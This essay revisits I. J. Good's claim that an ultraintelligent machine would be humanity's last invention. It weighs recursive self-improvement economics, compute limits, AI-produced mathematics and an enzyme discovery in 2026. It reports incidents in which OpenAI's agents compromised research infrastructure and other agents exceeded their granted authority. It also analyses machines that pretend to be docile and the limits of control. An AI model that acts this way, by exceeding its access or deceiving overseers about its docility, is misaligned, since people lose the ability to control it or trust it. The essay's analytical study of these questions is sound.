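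Forecasters are divided too. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. These are different events, but if Clark's happened and the system had enough chips, something like the other would probably follow soon afterwards.

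### Returns to research in software

Whether the loop of AI improving AI sustains itself depends on the returns to research. For chips, those returns were well above the level at which growth would, in theory, reach infinity in a finite time. Estimates for software are less certain, but they matter more because a company can change its software in days and needs years to build a chip factory.

Researchers at Epoch AI, and separately Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimated how quickly software research gets harder. Both groups found that progress would not accelerate by itself with a fixed number of researchers, which is also true of farming and chips. Software progress can therefore accelerate by itself only if better AI adds to the research effort. Eth and Davidson thought such acceleration quite possible once AI could do all the research.

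Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the condition in a world where AI does only some of the work. They measure the efficiency of AI software by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. Better software produces a more capable model, which adds to the research effort, which produces better software. The loop sustains its own acceleration if

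r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the returns to research, and u is the proportional increase in research effort that comes with one extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The 6.5 comes from past models, in which each doubling of training compute came with about 4.5 more points on the index. The calculation assumes that doubling software efficiency would have the same effect.

They calculate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch estimated in 2024 that efficiency triples every year, and they assume that research effort, which combines staff with computing for experiments, triples too. That makes r equal to 1. So u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each new point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make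 Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller than 15% a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If engineers became four times as fast over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but that they appear to be strengthening.

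With u at 9%, the left side of the condition is a little under 0.6. This number plays the same role as Yudkowsky's k, so the loop would more than double the growth that comes from extra people and chips, but growth would not keep accelerating if those inputs stopped growing. Even 0.6 is probably too high, because the reported fourfold gain applies to people's own tasks. By one estimate, salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the gain affects only that third, and computing can substitute for labour fairly easily, research effort rises by a factor of about 1.6 (the cube root of four), or 3% a point.

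The calculation may also be too pessimistic. It averages over more than a year in which the models improved a great deal. Suppose engineers' speed doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9% a point, but the latest gain would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

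The value of r is just as uncertain. The table shows what the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect would imply if research effort tripled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
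| Initial training (Epoch, 2024) | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whole development process (2025) | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| Whole development process (Epoch, 2026) | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate of software progress, a gain of 9% a point is already enough for acceleration. This doesn't show that an acceleration has started, because research effort may have grown much more than threefold by 2026, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing that goes to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. But whether the loop is too weak depends on which estimate of software progress one believes, and Cunningham and colleagues call their own calibration very rough. The companies have the data that would narrow the range, especially how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents.

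### Scarce computing power

A machine researcher needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas. If a company has millions of capable agents but no extra computing for experiments, most of the agents' ideas will have to wait to be tested. Epoch estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of released models, and the rest went into experiments and other training.

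How much this limits the loop depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Suppose labour accounts for a third of the cost of research and experiments for the rest. If a company can trade one for the other fairly easily, ten times as much labour would yield a little over twice as much research. If each idea needs a fixed amount of computing, the added labour would yield no more research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to work out which case is closer to the truth from how companies respond when the relative prices of labour and computing change, but their results were inconclusive.

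Better software lets the same chips run more experiments, and a clever researcher wastes fewer of them. Both points apply best to small experiments. Researchers can't always tell from a small model how a method will work in a large one, and the large models keep growing.

Work on the history of software progress, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as conclusive on this point, has found that new methods helped large training runs much more than small ones. They illustrate an extreme version with the equation

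C = min(A, T) × T

where C is the capability of the model, A is the quality of the software and T is the computing used to train it. If A and T are both 1, C is 1. Improving the software tenfold changes nothing, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 1. Increasing the computing tenfold as well raises C to 100. In such a world, a sudden leap in software from automated research would be worth little until somebody built more data centres. They also consider a more hopeful explanation, that companies found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have ever more chips. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of a fixed supply.

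The loop might also accelerate for a while and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total falls only from 100 units to 50.5, and further improvements to the same process would save almost nothing. AI is likely to cause spurts like this because it is best at improving parts that a computer can easily check. Some parts are also close to a natural limit. Code that already runs at 50% of its theoretical maximum speed can at most become twice as fast.

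For the same reason, an acceleration might stay narrow. AI could improve faster at programming and solving well-defined problems while its other abilities improve at the old rate, and the loop might then not lead to Good's ultraintelligent machine.

More money could loosen the limit on computing. Solomonoff assumed constant spending, but companies use better models to earn more and buy more chips. AI companies' revenue has been growing roughly threefold a year, although investors still pay for most of the spending. Reinvesting revenue adds a second loop, but a slower one, because it depends on building data centres and supplying them with power. Local opposition can also interrupt it, and caused at least 20 American data-centre projects to fall through in the first three months of 2026.

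### Developers who stop

Good assumed that once a machine could design better machines, those machines would be built, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped part of its development work. On 20 July it discovered that its agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, in an incident that also affected the AI company Hugging Face. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, after early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, it restricted work on that model to more secure research environments.

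OpenAI's figures show that, in the following week, the chips it allocated to Astra-class models for this kind of training fell by 59.2%. The chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the reduction. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%, because researchers found other uses for the computing. Pausing one model therefore delays that model but may do little to slow the research that leads to its successors.

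A developer that pauses alone falls further behind when progress is faster. With time horizons doubling every four months, a two-week pause is about an eighth of a doubling. In the last stage of Solomonoff's scenario, the price of computing halves in two weeks, so the same pause would put the developer one halving behind a rival that carried on.

Anthropic similarly wrote in June that a pause by one company would change who leads but achieve little else, and that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. It expects verification to be hard, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead.

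Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The following weekend Amodei published an essay in favour of regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued that companies would pace themselves safely without outside help, and that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

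## The last invention and the condition of control

Good expected machines to take over other fields as well as AI research. In his 1959 report, he wrote that once machines started designing better machines, people would hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to them and would no longer have to work. In his milder 1962 essay, he expected machines to tackle the hardest problems in science while human scientists "might have to take a back seat". The 1965 sentence about the last invention is nearly as sweeping as the 1959 report, but it is easier to defend because the word "need" leaves open the possibility that people will go on inventing.

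### What people would no longer need to do

Besides inventing for pleasure, people might keep inventing because their work still helped, even if machines were better at all of it. Suppose that in an hour a machine can design either 10 drugs or 100 chips, and a person can design either one drug or one chip. If the person designs a drug, the machine can design one drug fewer and use the six minutes it saves to design 10 more chips. The person's hour therefore adds 10 chip designs, even though the machine is faster at both tasks.

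Economists call this comparative advantage. It doesn't refute Good, because if every human inventor stopped work, the machines could still invent everything those people would have, only a little later. Comparative advantage also matters less as machines get cheaper. In the example, an hour of a person's work replaces six minutes of machine time, so if machine time costs $20 an hour, the person's hour is worth $2.

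Good's claim requires machines that can invent in every field where people want something, since people would still have inventions to make in any field where only they could make progress. The machines would also have to run experiments and build things. Otherwise people would still have to do the part of inventing that happens in laboratories and factories, such as making and testing a new vaccine. In 1962 Good assumed that the machines would design "low-grade robots", which would take orders from people but would probably have their brains in the main machines.

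The machines would also have to work on what people want. Good noted that they would create new wants by causing overpopulation, through the elimination of disease, and unemployment, through their robots. He expected them to make political and economic suggestions to compensate. People would then have to follow the advice, and Good joked that it should come in "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

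### The editor's objection

An editor of the 1962 book added a note to the end of Good's essay and signed it "A. Ed.", probably short for "associate editor". The Chess Programming Wiki's *Jack Good* lists A. J. Mayne and the biologist John Maynard Smith as Good's co-editors, so one of them probably wrote the note.

The editor warned that some problems might be so hard that even a very able machine would take a very long time to make progress on them. Such problems alone don't undermine Good's claim, because if people can't solve them either, they leave no invention that people need to make. Mathematics has many candidates. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that a website cataloguing the problems posed by Paul Erdős lists 1,217, of which 652 remain unsolved. The unsolved ones would count against Good only if people solved them while machines much better than today's kept failing.

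A more damaging objection is the editor's suggestion that human scientists might get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. Good's definition doesn't rule this out, because it covers a machine's intellectual abilities but not the evidence available to it. A machine could reason far better than any doctor and still make a worse diagnosis if the doctor had seen the patient and the machine had not.

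The objection was stronger in 1962, when people had to turn everything into code before a computer could use it. Today's models accept ordinary language and pictures, so a scientist who can describe an experience can give that description to a machine. Colleagues can't use an experience the scientist can't describe either, but it may still lead the scientist to a good guess that others can test. So the objection now applies mainly to hunches that people can't explain. Nobody knows how many discoveries depend on those, and a machine with its own instruments might have hunches that people lack.

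### Mathematics, where no laboratory is needed

Mathematics is the field where Good's claim could most easily come true. Proving a theorem takes no laboratory or factory, and mathematicians have already published long lists of questions they want answered. If machines cannot replace human inventors here, they are unlikely to do so anywhere else soon.

OpenAI published two large sets of results in 2026. In the summer, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each solving a long-standing open problem or making substantial progress on one. An early version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments. People then used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI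 had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving.

The second set was much larger and came with an answer to that question. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about 9% of the problems. This is a rough estimate, because a family can contain several results and OpenAI left out those it judged less significant. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive service.

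The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems, and a solution to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. Even if only these two are right, they would be remarkable results for any mathematician.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, after finding a sign error that invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, some because of faulty proofs and others because of unclear assumptions or missing citations. Those 17 papers are about 2.4% of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because it covers only what the company's own checks found within a day. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative admitted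 OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

The best protection against such errors is Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, about 215 had no Lean version. Even when a proof has been checked in Lean, the computer confirms only that the conclusion follows, not that the formal statement matches the original problem or that the result is new. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that independent mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance.

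People contributed less than they had in the summer. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, most of which other mathematicians had presumably posed, then selected and organised the significant results. Most results came from one fixed procedure. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions two exceptions, a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. People also edited the write-up of the zeta result for readability. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance they contained.

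Outside mathematicians did little to produce the results, but most of the checking has been left to them. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group on how to publish the manuscripts, and the group has not endorsed the findings. The Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, objecting that human verification was starting only after the company had released a huge number of machine-written texts.

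### An enzyme system and four years of earlier work

Biology is a harder test, because the machine needs facts that somebody has to gather through experiment or observation. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that Anthropic had credited its model with helping to find the system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*.

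If the group's account is right, people contributed much more here than in the mathematics. They had chosen the system, worked on it for years, and given the model some of the findings it used. Claude still contributed, as a colleague would by noticing something in another group's findings. But the two contributions are very hard to separate afterwards, and a company that sells the model has an obvious reason to emphasise the model's.

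The case also bears on the editor's objection. The Copenhagen group had evidence that others lacked, the kind of advantage the editor had in mind, but the group could put it into words and give it to the model. Without the group, Claude would have lacked access to that evidence, and lack of access may be a more common obstacle than evidence that nobody can put into words.

### Fewer inventions, or different ones

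In mathematics, people probably need to make fewer inventions now, in one respect. If the October proofs are correct, nobody needs to find a proof of those results any more. People still wanted an answer, chose the questions and checked the work, but that was most of what they did, and none of it is invention in Good's sense. He expected machines to serve people, so a machine that answers people's questions is doing what he described.

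But answering stated questions is only part of mathematics. Someone also has to invent the concepts used to state new ones, and new results tend to raise more questions. OpenAI says that an AI-generated disproof of one of Erdős's conjectures, which it shared in May 2026, has already inspired further developments. The number of unsolved problems may therefore not shrink even as machines solve more of them. Whether people need to solve the new ones depends on whether machines can keep up, and the October manuscripts don't provide evidence about that, because the model worked on problems that OpenAI gave it.

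In the enzyme case, on the Copenhagen group's account, people still had to do the years of research that produced the findings, and the model may have saved them some of the thinking that came afterwards. So far, machines have reduced the need for human invention where a problem is already well stated and a computer can check the answer. Elsewhere, as in the enzyme case, they have mostly changed which part of the work people do. For Good's claim to hold, people's share of the work would have to become unnecessary in every field. The shift between the two sets of mathematics results in 2026 was in that direction, but mathematics is the field where such a shift is easiest.

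### The condition that quotations leave out

Even if machines could make every invention, Good's claim would hold only if the machine were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat observes that this condition assumes people will not know how to control the machine themselves.

Good's condition is partly circular. People ask the machine how to control it because they don't know how, and the answer helps only if it is honest. But a machine that honestly explains how to restrain it is already quite docile, so its method can't be the source of that docility.

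Good's condition still has content, because answering one question requires much less docility than staying docile forever. A machine might be cooperative at first and become less so as it improves itself, so people could ask it early how to keep it cooperative. They could also ask a weaker machine that they trusted how to control a stronger one. Either way, people would have to make the first machine cooperative without its help, and Good did not explain how. He also overlooked that a willing machine might not know the answer.

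People would also have trouble recognising a bad answer. Suppose that before asking, they think the machine has a 70% chance of being docile. If a machine that only pretended to be docile would be just as likely as a docile one to offer a convincing method, the probability stays at 70% after the offer. If a pretender would offer one only a third as often, the probability rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%. The offer is strong evidence only if pretenders would rarely make it, and a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity should be good at pretending.

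People might not need to trust the machine if it gave them a control method they could check, as they can check a proof in Lean that they could never have found. But a computer can check a proof only against an exact statement of what it should prove. There is no agreed formal statement of what it means for a machine to be under control, so a valid proof might establish the wrong thing.

In 1959 Good had given the responsibility to the builders, writing that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The builders would set this aim before the machine could advise them, which avoids circularity, but setting it is also the harder task. In 1962 he answered people who thought machines could have no motives because they felt neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that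 homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. A homing missile does pursue an aim, but it hits whatever it has locked on to, whether or not its makers chose the right target.

Turing, Good's former chief at Bletchley Park, had raised a similar worry in 1951, writing that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as Muehlhauser (2012) recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Vinge later complained in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The comparison applies if the builders fail to give the machine the right aims, but it is otherwise weaker because rabbits did not design people or choose what people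 want.

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents exceeded the authority people had given them show that docility doesn't come automatically with ability. Those agents were far from ultraintelligent, so developers can't assume that a more capable machine will be docile without work to make it so.

### A selfish machine and a single oracle

Good's 1962 essay contains two other remarks about control, and both depend on the machines' cooperation. In one, Good proposes letting a selfish machine improve itself instead of designing its own replacement. This keeps the intelligence explosion going but doesn't make the machine any less selfish. People would be giving more power to a machine that had just put its own interests ahead of theirs. Good wrote of "permitting" the machine to grow, which assumes that people could still refuse.

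Good's other remark is about rivalry between countries. He thought there should eventually be only one ultraintelligent machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and presumably decide to connect themselves into one. He called this a possible route to world government and added, "Oracles of the world unite!"

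In Good's joking story, the machines decide to merge, and their governments seem to have no say. He didn't explain why a machine that had made such a decision would then accept orders from the United Nations. A single machine would remove the danger of war between machines, but it would also leave people no independent machine to ask whether the first was lying.

Good forecast the machine again in a 1970 paper, and he still thought that the problem needed an institution. The paper's abstract emphasises the machine's dangers as well as its promise and suggests starting an association to deal with the dangers. It also mentions a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerised international cooperation.

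### Good's change of mind

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. According to Barrat, nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and probably only Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, knew that it existed. She told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and later gave Barrat a copy of the biography with some other papers.

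The biography, which Good wrote in the third person, quotes the 1965 paper's opening sentence, about the survival of man. Good explains that he wrote those words during the Cold War and now "suspects" that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thinks that international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people are lemmings, which are popularly believed to follow one another over cliffs.

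The quoted sentence matches the printed paper, apart from a hyphen. The rest of the wording depends on Barrat's transcription. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* confirms the award, but its long account of his career omits the remark. Barrat is careless with some details, such as Good's birth year, which he gives as 1915 instead of 1916, but that is no reason to think he misquoted a document he had in front of him. Pendleton's recollection also supports the general sense.

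The original sentence means that people will not survive unless they build the machine early. Read literally, the corrected sentence means that people will not become extinct unless they build it early, which doesn't imply that building it will kill them. The remark about machines taking over makes it clear that Good meant something stronger, but "suspects" is weaker than "believes".

Barrat calls the note a U-turn, which is only partly right. Good had mentioned extermination in 1959, and in 1965 he was unsure whether the machine would be a good thing. He also kept the idea of an intelligence explosion, since he still expected machines to surpass people and take over. But he had come to think the bad outcome was more likely, because of international competition. In 1962 he had expected rival machines to end that competition by joining together. By 1998 he thought competition would stop people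 from keeping control.

The note also contradicts part of the forecast. If Good's 1965 probability covered the control condition as well, it implied better than even odds that the machine would be docile. Someone who suspects the machine will lead to extinction can hardly give it those odds, so by 1998 Good had probably stopped believing that it would be the last invention people need make, at least in the sense he had intended.
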